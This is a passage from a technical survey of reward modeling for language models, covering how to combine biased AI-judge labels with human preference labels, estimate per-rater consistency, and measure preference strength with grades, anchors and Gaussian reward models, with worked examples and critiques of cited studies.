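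The judge's own uncertainty can't replace this step. A developer can get soft labels, which contain more information than a single verdict, by reading the judge's probabilities or by repeating the comparison with different response orders and prompts. But these labels reflect how often the judge would change its answer, and on Yagubyan's median question they would still have been around 0.95. A developer could instead estimate each source's λ jointly with the rewards, or train a judge to report what share of people would pick each response.

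### Correcting the judge's labels

Regression removes only the biases that the developer thought to include. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, avoid naming them by correcting the training loss directly:

corrected loss = loss on the AI-labeled set − (loss with judge labels − loss with human labels),

where both terms in parentheses come from the shared set. Suppose the judge picks response a at rate q and people pick it at rate p. The first term has slope σ(d) − q with respect to the gap d, and the difference in parentheses has slope p − q. Subtracting leaves σ(d) − p, so the best-fitting gap is the log-odds of the human choice rate. In the code example, it falls from 4 to 0.5. In the last row of the length table, it changes from −0.8 to 0.3, so a single subtraction repairs both scale and direction.

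This correction works only for kinds of pairs that the shared set covers. Xia and colleagues reweight the shared pairs to resemble the AI-labeled ones, but weights can't make up for a kind of response that is missing. A small shared set can also overcorrect. Suppose the judge picks response a 98% of the time in the large set. If the judge happens to pick it 90% of the time in the shared set and people pick it 95% of the time there, the correction adds the 5-point difference and gives a rate of 103%, which no finite gap fits.

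The method needs fewer human labels when the judge is good. In Xia and colleagues' error bound, the shared set's contribution scales with the square root of the ratio of the disagreement rate to the number of human labels. At a 10% disagreement rate, 1,000 human labels make that contribution about as small as 10,000 would if the judge's labels had no value.

In one experiment, a small model learned to write positive movie reviews from data in which 20% of pairs had both kinds of label. The corrected method beat the starting model 93.3% of the time, compared with 83.9% for ordinary training on the mixed labels and 96.1% for training on correct labels throughout. However, GPT-4o-mini supplied the "human" labels, and the "biased" labels were the correct ones with 40% flipped at random, so the experiment tests how well the method corrects random noise. According to the algebra, the method should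 also remove a real judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers, but these results don't demonstrate that.

### Reweighting the examples

Reweighting keeps every label as it is and changes how much each example counts in training. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) learn the weights from a small, trusted target set. They train a reward model, calculate how slightly changing each example's weight would have affected the loss on the target set, adjust the weights and repeat.

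One study combined 45,000 comparisons labeled by users of Arena, a site for comparing chatbots, with 110,000 labeled by Gemini 3 Flash. With equal weights, the mixture did better than the Gemini labels alone but no better than the human labels alone. With learned weights, it did best. Banerjee and colleagues also found little benefit from unweighted mixing. At a fixed budget of $13,000, their mixtures almost always did worse than the better of the two sources alone. However, an AI judge scored those results, which may have favored the AI-labeled data.

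A developer with few trusted labels can train on them or use them to set the weights for the training data. In science and coding, where Driss and colleagues had extra labels, they got the best results at every label budget by reserving 250 pairs to set the weights and training on the rest. A weighting rule learned with a 0.5-billion-parameter model also improved models of up to 7 billion parameters.

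Reweighting is less effective at correcting the scale of the gaps. Where both sources have labeled similar pairs, it moves the gap toward the one that the more heavily weighted source would produce alone. If people choose the better code 62% of the time and the judge 98%, equal weights give a gap of 1.4, and giving people nine times as much weight as the judge reduces it to about 0.65. But if only the judge has labeled code, giving all the code a tenth of the weight leaves the best-fitting gap at about 4, although the network may fit code less closely when it has to trade it off against other domains.

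Weighting examples unequally within a domain can reduce a bias by favoring the examples that the judge labels correctly. Driss and colleagues prove this for a simplified linear problem in which the biased labels are correct for half of the possible inputs. Given enough data, selecting examples using a small target set reduces the error to zero, while training on everything and then fine-tuning on the target set does not. Selection works only if the judge is right often enough, and on a wide enough range of examples, for the remaining data to teach the correct preference.

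### Routing comparisons to people

A developer who is still collecting labels can also choose which comparisons to send to people. In the hybrid approach of Miranda and colleagues (2025), people label selected comparisons and an AI judge labels the rest. Sending people the pairs on which the judge is least certain misses its confident mistakes, which produce the largest wrong gaps.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, look for such mistakes by comparing the judge's probability with the average from several other models. They treat that average as the true choice rate and calculate the judge's expected squared error. If the judge gives 95% and the other models average 50%, the expected error is 0.45. If both figures are 50%, it is 0.25, and if both are 95%, it is 0.05. The method sends the first case to people before the other two. It can also prioritize individuals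 whose preferences the judge predicts worst.

With true labels for 20% of the comparisons and soft AI labels for the rest, this method recovered 75% to 86% of the difference in predictive performance between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone. The preferences came from simulated personas, so the test didn't include real human inconsistency. The method also can't detect a bias that the other models share with the judge.

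Routing can make the mismatch in scale worse. If difficult ethics questions go to people and routine code goes to the judge, the source of the label depends almost entirely on the domain, as in the example at the start of this section. A developer who uses routing should still send a random sample of the easy comparisons to people, so that the shared set covers both domains.

### Letting human labels guide the judge

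In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used human labels to direct AI labeling on a much larger scale. They started with 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people checked a small set of "gold" labels under detailed rules, using search engines and AI assistants. The researchers trained a reward model on AI-generated "silver" labels and tested it on the gold ones. For each gold pair it got wrong or was unsure about, they retrieved up to eight similar unverified pairs. Several language models then labeled those pairs, with similar human-labeled examples in the prompt. This cycle ran eight times and produced about a million pairs.

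The second stage used no further human labels. If the reward model was already confident in a pair's label, the researchers kept the pair without relabeling it. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model outperformed every earlier open reward model on all seven benchmarks tested.

The examples in the prompt can reduce a judge's bias by showing it what people chose in similar cases, but they don't put human and AI labels on the same scale. Liu and colleagues collected choices instead of scores because they considered it impractical to hold people and language models to a shared scoring standard. However, the reward gaps learned from choices still depend on each source's λ.

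Filtering by confidence can widen the gaps further. If labels on one kind of pair split 75 to 25 and a filter keeps only those that match the reward model's prediction, the remaining labels are unanimous and act like hard labels. Benchmarks that check only which response scores higher would not detect the change.

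## Estimating a consistency parameter for each rater or source

A developer who knows which source gave each label can also put λ into the reward model's loss and estimate it. All sources share one reward function r, and each source s has its own λ. A source can be a person, a rater pool, an AI judge or a whole dataset:

P(source s picks a over b) = σ(λₛ · (r(a) − r(b))).

The loss for each label is −log σ(λₛ · (r(chosen) − r(rejected))), and training adjusts the rewards and the λs together.

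The unit of reward is still arbitrary, so the developer has to fix one number to set it. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) fixes the spread of the utilities, and *Finding the Signal in the Spam* rescales the rewards to a root-mean-square of 1. Setting λ to 1 for one trusted source is easier to interpret, because each reward gap then equals that source's log-odds.

Suppose sources A and B each label the same three pairs many times:

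| | A picks the better response | A's log-odds | B picks the better response | B's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 73% | 1 | 56% | 0.25 |
| Pair 2 | 88% | 2 | 62% | 0.5 |
| Pair 3 | 95% | 3 | 68% | 0.75 |

A's log-odds are four times B's on every pair, so if A's λ is set to 1, B's λ is 0.25 and the reward gaps are 1, 2 and 3. An ordinary reward model trained on equal numbers of labels from both sources would give pair 2 a gap of 1.1 instead of 2.

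The constant ratio is also evidence that the two sources have the same utilities up to scale. If A and B favored different responses on a fourth pair, no positive λ would fit. Single pairs rarely have enough labels for this check, but a developer can compare the sources' log-odds within groups of similar pairs.

Estimating λ also changes how much each label counts. One label adds λ²p(1 − p) of information about a reward gap, where p is that source's win probability. Matching one label from A takes 16 from B on close pairs and about seven at a gap of 2. Without separate λs, an erratic source counts as much as a steady one. *Who can we trust?* (2026) makes the same point about AI judges, since training on several judges' probabilities is equivalent to averaging them first. It gives each judge its own parameter and finds that one per judge is often enough, even when judges assess several aspects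 of quality.

Individual raters often give too few labels for a precise estimate of λ. MultiPref has 227 annotators, who gave about 184 labels each on average. If a rater's true λ is 1 and typical gaps are 1, that many labels give a 95% margin of error of about 0.33, even if the rewards are known exactly. With 20 labels, the margin is 1.0, so an estimate of 1 could come from a rater who chooses at random or one who is twice as consistent as the reference. A common remedy is a prior, which pulls imprecise estimates toward a typical value. *E$^3$mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on emotion, uses a prior with a mean of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. It describes the result as a model estimate, not an independent measure of accuracy.

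The benefit on real data can be small. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* used 250,249 comparisons in which 4,091 workers judged which of two faces was older. Estimating λ for each worker raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 79.01% to 79.21%. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed on large age differences, so few careless ones remained. When the researchers added artificial spammers, up to 44% of the workforce, the ordinary model's ranking got much worse and the methods that estimated λ held up best. These tests measure only the order of the items, so they don't show whether the gaps were the right size.

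### Sources that never label the same kind of pair

In the earlier example of a merged dataset, an AI judge labeled all the code and people labeled all the ethics questions. The log-odds were 4 on the code pair and 1 on the ethics pair. With people's λ set to 1, these solutions fit equally well:

| Judge's λ | Reward gap on code | Reward gap on ethics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1 |

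This is the same ambiguity between λ and utility that arises on a single prompt, but across a whole domain. Training will still produce a value for the judge's λ, but that value will depend on the starting point or on any penalty in the loss. For example, a penalty that pulls λ toward 1 leaves the code gap at 4, the same as without the correction.

The developer can again use a shared set, by having people label some of the code. If they pick the better code 62% of the time, only the last row fits. The sources don't all need to overlap with each other. If A overlaps with B and B with C, the developer can work out C's λ relative to A's, though the errors in the two ratios add up.

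Having people and the judge rate the same items puts the judge on the human scale, but people's own λ still differs between code and ethics. Fitting a single λ for people hides that difference. If we fit a separate λ for people on ethics, we again can't separate their consistency from the size of the reward gaps.

### Making λ a function of the rater's profile

When each person gives too few labels for a personal λ, the developer can predict λ from what is known about the person. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, borrow a scale function from choice modeling, where Fiebig, Keane and colleagues published it in 2010. For a rater with profile x,

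λ(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ₁ψ₁(x) + γ₂ψ₂(x) + …

Each ψ is a known feature of the profile, such as an age group, and training estimates the γs. The first term has no coefficient to estimate, which fixes the unit.

The reward is a weighted sum of features from a language model, with weights θ. The loss is convex in θ when the consistency parameters γ are fixed, and in γ when θ is fixed, but not in both together, so the usual guarantees for convex optimization don't apply. Liu, Lu and Sun use alternating gradient descent, which takes a small step in θ, then one in γ, and repeats. Their convergence proof covers only starting points close enough to the true values. From there, the error shrinks geometrically until it reaches a floor set by the amount of data.

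They also derive confidence intervals for the rewards. These intervals are wider than they would be if γ were known. In simulations with 600 comparisons, nominal 95% intervals contained the true reward 94.9% to 95.3% of the time.

For real data, they turned participants' scores for first-turn answers in PRISM into 42,306 pairs. The reward used 2,048 features from OPT-1.3b, a small language model, and λ used 38 features of the rater. Some of the estimated effects were:

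| Rater characteristic | Added to λ | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 55–64 | 0.283 | 0.277 to 0.289 |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | 0.203 | 0.196 to 0.210 |
| Located in the US | 0.158 | 0.149 to 0.167 |
| Never married | 0.130 | 0.126 to 0.134 |
| Fluent in English | 0.009 | 0.004 to 0.014 |
| Unsure about having used one directly | −0.079 | −0.087 to −0.070 |

Each number is relative to a baseline group. At a reward gap of 2, being aged 55–64 adds about 0.57 to the log-odds of picking the higher-scoring answer.

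The intervals look much too narrow. They treat the pairs as independent, but PRISM has only 1,500 participants, with about 28 pairs each, and several pairs can come from one set of scores. Such precision would be hard to get even if the pairs were independent. A single label's information about one of these effects is at most a quarter of the squared reward gap, so a margin of 0.004 from 42,306 labels requires typical gaps of about 5, whereas the two example pairs in the paper have gaps of 0.02 and 1.5. The directions of the effects may be right, but the third decimal place is unreliable.

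Liu, Lu and Sun then use the reward intervals to choose among N responses to a prompt. Ordinary best-of-N picks the response with the highest estimated reward, while their pessimistic version picks the one with the highest lower bound. If one response scores 1.2 ± 1.0 and another 1.0 ± 0.3, the pessimistic version picks the second, because its lower bound is 0.7 and the first's is 0.2.

The test covered 805 prompts with up to 128 responses each, and a separate reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, graded the winners. Across four versions of best-of-N and five values of N, the pessimistic rule did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. It improved plain best-of-N by 0.7% to 2.2%. Scores under both rules still fell by about 17% between 40 and 128 responses, so pessimism did little against over-optimization. Because both rules used the same reward model, the experiment doesn't test whether a varying λ produced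 better rewards than a constant one.

The theory assumes that raters' profiles are independent of the prompts and responses they judge. Under that assumption, enough variety among both raters and responses ensures a well-behaved fit. But PRISM participants write their own prompts. If older participants ask more about topics where answers differ greatly in quality, and the reward features miss some of that difference, it can appear in the fit as greater consistency with age. In the extreme case, each group writes only about its own topic, which creates the same problem as the judge who labels only code. Assigning prompts to raters at random would avoid this.

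Choice modelers have doubts about the method even with good data. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, accept that people differ in scale but call it misguided to try to separate these differences from differences in taste. Choices depend only on the product of λ and the utility difference, so we can't tell from the choices whether someone is less consistent or cares less about everything. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models*, show that a standard model in which taste weights vary and may be correlated already allows for differences in scale. The generalized model of Fiebig and colleagues is a restricted form of that standard model.

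### Measuring care with golden questions and repeats

A developer can measure raters' care more directly with golden questions, which are comparisons with known answers mixed in with the real ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues argue that the answers should be nearly certain and that the questions should look like the rest. They suggest taking the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident and having experts check them. On most of six datasets, the model matched the human label for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth.

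An experiment with 90 annotators compared realistic golden questions with obvious attention checks like "Please select the first option". For each type, annotators were split by whether they got every test question right. The difference in accuracy on ordinary questions between the two groups was larger with the golden questions, so those questions were better at identifying careful annotators.

A developer can also estimate λ from golden questions. At a reward gap of 5, a rater with λ = 1 is right 99% of the time, compared with 92% for λ = 0.5 and 82% for λ = 0.3. But a rater who flips 10% of labels at random would appear to have λ = 0.44. On close pairs, those flips shrink the gap by only about a fifth, so a correction based on λ = 0.44 would overcorrect badly. The developer therefore also needs some moderately difficult test questions with known win rates rather than known answers.

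Repeated items avoid the need for a right answer. In Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, a rater pays attention to a share η of comparisons and guesses on the rest. The chance of giving the same answer twice is

½ + η(1 − δ)/2,

where δ reflects how much even an attentive rater wavers. With δ = 0.1, full attention gives 95% agreement and 80% attention gives 86%. About 100 repeats distinguish the two with a 5% chance of error in each direction.

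Comparing raters with an expert can take far more labels. Suppose the expert and an attentive rater each pick the better response 70% of the time. A rater who is always attentive then agrees with the expert on 58% of comparisons, and one who is attentive 80% of the time agrees on 56.4%. Telling these two raters apart takes about 10,000 comparisons. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that even an ideal test, with access to the true preference probabilities, needs 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator on three of four datasets.

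Repeats have an advantage only if attentive raters hold firm views. If the 70% arises because each rater wavers, two answers from the same attentive person also match only 58% of the time, and repeats are no better than an expert. The 68% agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* lies between these cases. If those participants were fully attentive, detecting a drop to 80% attention would take nearly 1,900 repeats.

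### Reliability-aware training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses estimated rater reliability to choose labels and weight them. The method assumes that every comparison has one true answer, which is a, b or a tie. For each rater, it estimates a table of how often they give each label for each possible true answer. It alternates between inferring the true answers from the tables and updating the tables from the inferred answers. A rater's reliability is their average probability of giving the true label.

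The method then drops comparisons it infers to be ties and weights the others by how strongly reliable raters agree. With equally reliable raters and the default scaling, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–1 split gets 0.59.

With DPO on MultiPref, this raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 78.2% to 77.1%. Removing the pairs that annotators had marked as least confident, without estimating reliability, raised Llama's win rate to 45.2%, about half the gain.

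Despite its name, the method doesn't put gaps on a common scale. Each remaining pair still has a hard label, and giving the pair a smaller weight doesn't make its best-fitting gap finite. The tables also have no term for how close a pair is, whereas with λ, a "wrong" choice on a close pair is very weak evidence of carelessness.

The reliability scores should be read with caution. On MultiPref, the lowest scores belonged mainly to annotators who gave very few labels. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list as a stand-in. They found systematic differences between positions, but labels in the same position may come from different people.

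### Carelessness or a minority view

The main objection to all these methods is that a low λ may belong to a careful person who disagrees with the majority. Suppose most raters have λ = 1 and every pair has a gap of 2. One rater is equally consistent but has the opposite preference on a quarter of the pairs. This rater picks the majority's favorite 69% of the time, so the estimated λ is 0.40. The rater's labels then have about a sixth of the normal influence on close pairs, including those where the rater disagrees with the majority. As that influence shrinks, the shared reward function moves closer to the majority, which lowers the estimate further.

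The PRISM results can be read this way. If Americans supply a large share of the labels, the reward function will fit American tastes best, and people elsewhere will get a lower λ without being any less careful. The method of Huang and colleagues has a similar effect because it assumes one true answer. The share of MultiPref comparisons classed as ties, and therefore dropped, rose from 12% under simple voting to 29% under their method. Some of these were surely ambiguous, but others may have been real disagreements.

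The developer can distinguish dissenting raters from careless ones by asking some questions twice. The dissenting rater in the example would repeat their answer 79% of the time, like everyone else, while a careless rater with λ = 0.40 would do so 57% of the time. The developer can tell them apart with about 50 repeats. Without repeats, the developer can compare low-λ raters with each other, since those who share a minority view agree with one another more than careless raters do. This comparison can't distinguish a rater whose view is unique from a careless one.

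Another reply is to judge each rater against their own group. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) infers a separate true label for each group and treats only departures from that label as possible errors. In a simulation of 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority, its estimates of competence had a correlation of 0.81 with true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE, which assumes one truth for everyone. The simulation favors NUTMEG because the simulated annotators behave as NUTMEG assumes.

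Small groups remain a problem because their views take more labels to recover. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover its views with 92% accuracy, but at 10% it took more than 15. On real data, using groups based on age, gender, race and education, the method improved predictions of politeness ratings but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to disagreements that don't follow group lines, such as whether swearing makes an encouraging remark offensive. In these cases, a rater who disagrees with the rest of their group can still look careless.

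*Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) offers a more flexible model for AI judges. A judge's score for an item is the consensus score times the judge's sensitivity, plus that judge's own deviation. A judge with low sensitivity and small deviations is noisy, while one with large deviations holds a different view from the panel, as a coding expert might. The method needs enough comparisons to estimate each judge's own ranking. AI judges can label as many pairs as the developer will pay for, but the 28 pairs from a typical PRISM participant would be too few.

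None of these replies justifies a λ estimated from one label per pair on contested prompts. It is safer to estimate λ from comparisons where values shouldn't matter, such as a correct sum against an incorrect one, and to apply it elsewhere only after checking it with repeated comparisons, because a rater who is careless about arithmetic may be very attentive to questions about religion.

### What a negative λ means

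A source with a negative λ reliably prefers the response with the lower shared reward. At λ = −1, its choices are as informative as those of a source with λ = 1, but training treats each vote for a response as evidence against it.

This is useful if a file has its "chosen" and "rejected" columns swapped, or if a rater kept picking the worse response, whether deliberately or from misreading the instructions. In simulations where λ ranged evenly from −1 to 1, *Finding the Signal in the Spam* found that models without a separate λ for each rater ranked items poorly, because honest and reversed votes largely canceled out.

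A sincere rater with tastes opposite to the majority's also gets a negative λ. Training would then use that person's vote for a concise answer as a reason to make answers longer, which is worse than ignoring the vote. Developers should restrict λ to zero or above in training. If a source's unrestricted estimate is negative, they should read a sample of its labels before deciding whether to reverse them.

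## Measuring preference strength separately from disagreement

A developer can put raters on a common scale by using a separate λ for each, but still can't tell from choices alone how large the utility difference is on a particular prompt. To measure that, the developer can also ask raters how much better the winner is, ask whether each response is good enough on its own, or time the choice. Each method works only if something stays constant across prompts or raters.

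### Asking how much better

A utility difference of 1 with λ = 2 and a difference of 4 with λ = 0.5 both give a win rate of 88%. Now suppose raters can also call a response "much better", and do so whenever the difference they feel at that moment exceeds 2. If u is the underlying utility difference, then

P("much better") = σ(λ(u − 2)).

The probability of a "much better" grade is 12% when u = 1 and λ = 2, but 73% when u = 4 and λ = 0.5. The grades therefore distinguish two cases that no number of plain choices could. The log-odds of winning minus the log-odds of "much better" equals 2λ, so the developer can solve for λ and then for u.

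The calculation requires the cutoff to be 2 on every prompt. If raters call a poem "much better" by the standards of poems, the cutoff scales with the utilities, and the ambiguity between λ and utility returns.

A grade may record how sure a rater feels as well as how strongly they prefer a response. The repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* can't separate the two, since either would make "much better" choices more stable.

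### Margins and weights

The usual ways of training on grades don't attempt this separation. For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta experimented with subtracting a margin m from the gap:

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m),

with m running from 0 for "negligibly better" to 3 for "significantly better". Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, instead multiplied the ordinary loss by m, so that a "much better" label counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one.

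The packing list and the painkiller question show how these changes affect the best-fitting gaps. Suppose everyone has only a slight preference about the packing list's bullet points (m = 1). On the painkiller question, suppose the 60% who prefer the warning call it "much better" (m = 3), and the 40% who prefer the direct answer call it "slightly better" (m = 1).

| Training loss | Gap for bullet points | Gap for warning |
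|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.94 | 0.41 |
| With margin | 3.90 | 2.40 |
| Multiplied by m | 2.94 | 1.50 |

Both methods widen the warning's gap, but the bullet points still have a larger one, even though the warning is 29 times as important by average utility. Each gap then reflects both how much raters agree and how strong they say their preferences are, in proportions that depend on the values someone picked for m.

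Wang and colleagues also compared two rating styles on the same responses. Annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, then graded their preference between the two, without the option of a tie. The team trained 70-billion-parameter models on each kind of label. On RewardBench, the models trained with the ordinary loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5, the one trained with the multiplied loss scored 92.7, and one trained to predict the helpfulness scores reached 93.0. Training that last model further with the multiplied loss raised its score to 93.7.

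These differences are small, and RewardBench only checks which response scores higher. Because raters' agreement on the raw grades was moderate (a weighted κ of 0.489), the researchers had also dropped the pairs most relevant here, namely the 10% with the widest disagreement and the 22% whose average grade rounded to zero. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about preference strength on contested prompts.

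Direct comparisons were a finer measure of preference than helpfulness scores. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, annotators still showed a consistent preference when they compared the responses directly.

### Learning the cutoffs

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the cutoffs between grades from the data, so nobody has to choose a margin. With grades from −3 to 3, six cutoffs divide the possible gaps into seven intervals. For each cutoff ζ,

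P(grade above ζ) = σ(gap − ζ).

Suppose the cutoffs lie at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3. A gap of 2 then produces "much better" 27% of the time, "better" 35%, "slightly better" 20%, and a tie or the opposite preference 18%. Training minimizes the negative log probability of the grade the raters gave. It also penalizes large cutoffs, because otherwise a model that already sorts every pair correctly could keep lowering its loss by increasing the rewards and cutoffs together.

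This model doesn't separate strength from consistency either, since it assumes the same amount of noise on every pair. If half the raters grade response *a* "much better" and the other half grade response *b* "much better", the best-fitting gap is 0. At that gap, the model with these cutoffs predicts that only 9% of grades will be "much better" in either direction. To represent such a pair, a developer would have to add a λ that varies by prompt.

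The symmetric version of the method had the best average in 7 of 12 combinations of base model, dataset and benchmark. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Existing reward models with cutoffs fitted afterwards reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%. Always answering "about equal" would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one level about 55% of the time, based on the grade frequencies that Wang and colleagues report. The learned model therefore predicts strength, though not very precisely, and the models calibrated afterwards do worse than a constant guess.

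Afsharrad and colleagues tested two kinds of label noise. Moving every training label one level up or down at random left the RewardBench average at 84.6, against 84.3 with clean labels. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones lowered it to 80.4, and replacing half lowered it to 75.7. The paper calls the one-level changes "systematic shift noise", but each label is equally likely to move either way, so the changes don't imitate a rater who is always too generous. They also never reverse a preference, because a "slightly better" label can become at most a tie. They would therefore hardly affect scores on a benchmark that checks only the order of two responses.

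The learned-cutoff model's gap averaged 0.50 on the RewardBench pairs it ranked wrongly, compared with 3.83 for an ordinary model. Some of that improvement may be a change of scale, since the penalty on cutoffs keeps all the rewards smaller.

### Comparing grades within one rater

Raters also use grades differently, so one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", but the cutoffs above are the same for everyone. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each rater's comparisons separately, from strongest to weakest preference, and trains the reward gaps to follow that order. This needs only each rater's own ordering to be right, but it can't show whether one rater cares more than another.

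On MultiPref, adding stated strength in this way improved accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that self-reported strength is noisy and that many raters gave most pairs the same grade, which leaves few differences to rank. Ranking pairs by how many raters agreed, without grouping by rater, raised accuracy by 3.0 points. Agreement may be the better signal for a developer who only wants accuracy, but it doesn't help separate strength from agreement.

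### A mean and a spread for each response

Another approach changes what the reward model outputs. A Gaussian reward model gives each response a mean r and a spread s, and treats the utility of that response as a draw from a bell curve. The win probability is

P(a beats b) = Φ((r_a − r_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which plays the part that σ plays in an ordinary reward model. Disagreement can now widen the spread without shrinking the difference in means. The spread doesn't separate raters who waver from raters who hold opposite views, since either would widen it.

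Choices alone can't determine the scale of these means and spreads. In a Gaussian model trained on HelpSteer2, the two were strongly correlated, which suggests that the model had not learned to separate quality from disagreement.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, May 2026) fixes the scale with judgments of single responses. Does the response clear a low bar, τ₁? Does it clear a higher one, τ₂? If the shares of "yes" answers are q₁ and q₂, let z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂), the points on the bell curve that correspond to those shares. Then

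s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s · z₁.

With the bars at −1 and 1, here are two pairs that both have a win probability of 84%:

| Response | Clears low bar | Clears high bar | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing list, better layout | 98.3% | 24.0% | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Packing list, worse layout | 76.0% | 1.7% | −0.5 | 0.71 |
| Medical advice, safer answer | 88.1% | 59.3% | 1.5 | 2.12 |
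| Medical advice, riskier answer | 40.7% | 11.9% | −1.5 | 2.12 |

For the safer medical answer, z₁ is 1.179 and z₂ is 0.236, so the spread is 2 / 0.943 = 2.12 and the mean is −1 + 2.12 × 1.179 = 1.5. The means differ by 3 for the medical answers and by 1 for the packing lists. The win probabilities alone are not enough to determine these differences.

The formula is sensitive to errors in the shares. If 69% of judges had passed the safer answer on the high bar instead of 59%, its mean would have been about 2.5. With ten judges, one changed vote moves the share by 10 percentage points. The bars must also mean the same thing on every prompt, as the cutoff for "much better" had to.

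### Where the anchors came from

The method trains a network to output r and s, rather than applying the formula to each response directly. The loss combines the soft preference labels with the yes-or-no answers, which the paper calls anchor labels.

Those answers came from models, not people. The researchers scored every response with an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and separately with two AI judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which graded six qualities such as accuracy and clarity. They set the bars so that a quarter of responses fell below the low one and a quarter cleared the high one. The scorer's errors carry over into any strength measured this way. If a judge overrates long answers, for example, they will clear the bars too often and get inflated means.

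Each scorer also gave each response a single score, so the anchor labels contain no disagreement between people about whether that response was good enough. In the paper's simulation, by contrast, every anchor label came from a fresh draw of a noisy utility. The method recovered the true means and spreads better than a plain Gaussian model did, even with up to 40% of the anchor labels corrupted. This result supports the mathematics, but the simulated labels differ from those that real scorers supply.

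Human anchors would replace the scorers' biases with human ones. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A developer who collects human anchors therefore needs several judges per response, and repeated ratings to check that each judge is consistent.

### Results on four datasets

The researchers trained models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, whose ten "annotators" are reward models. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for 1-billion-parameter models, followed by the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted win probability. Lower Brier scores are better, and a model that always predicts 50% gets 0.25.

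| Training data | Hard labels | Soft labels | Gaussian | Anchors from Skywork | Anchors from DeepSeek Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 58.6%, 0.310 | 44.7%, 0.264 | 48.1%, 0.264 | 67.0%, 0.216 | 58.6%, 0.241 |
| HelpSteer2 | 73.5%, 0.198 | 72.2%, 0.204 | 68.7%, 0.219 | 74.9%, 0.200 | 72.7%, 0.198 |
| HelpSteer3 | 64.8%, 0.252 | 69.1%, 0.222 | 65.7%, 0.237 | 71.6%, 0.205 | 71.5%, 0.202 |
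| PersonalLLM | 68.6%, 0.270 | 71.3%, 0.239 | 70.6%, 0.236 | 71.7%, 0.210 | 70.3%, 0.223 |

The plain Gaussian model did no better overall than an ordinary one, as we'd expect if choices can't determine its extra output. Anchors from Skywork gave the highest accuracy on all four datasets, with the largest gain on MultiPref, where the soft-label model was below chance. With 8-billion-parameter models, the Skywork anchors raised MultiPref accuracy from 72.6% to 82.9%, but on HelpSteer2 the plain Gaussian model (88.2%) did about as well as the anchored ones (87.6% to 88.8%).

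Soft labels again gave ordinary models smaller gaps than hard labels did. Anchors weakened the correlation between mean and spread, so some of the disagreement could widen the spread instead of shrinking the gap.

The accuracy gains may not come entirely from separating strength and disagreement. Skywork scores 93.1% on RewardBench, so a model that learned to copy its scores would improve too. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, Skywork's anchors improved the four small models by only 0.1 to 1.3 points over soft labels. But copying is probably not the whole explanation, because the 8-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref with DeepSeek Flash's anchors reached 83.1% on RewardBench, while DeepSeek Flash itself scores 81.7%. A useful control would be to train an ordinary reward model with the same scores as extra data and see how much of the gain remains.

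The researchers also used the MultiPref models to pick the best of up to 64 responses and to train a small language model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They scored the results with UltraRM-13b, a separate reward model. The anchored models did best at picking responses. In PPO, the language models trained with anchored rewards scored well throughout, while the scores of those trained with hard-label and plain Gaussian rewards soon fell.

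Picking responses worked even better when the score was a low percentile of each response's distribution rather than its mean. At the 10th percentile, a response with a mean of 1.5 and a spread of 2.12 scores −1.2, below one with a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.71, which scores −0.4. Scoring this way favors responses that the model rates as uncontroversial. Another reward model graded the picks, so the experiment can't show whether people would have agreed.

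### Margins from the model's own predictions

Some methods infer strength without asking anyone. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, trained a reward model for chatbots that play fictional characters. They kept the network's ability to predict text and used it to set the margin:

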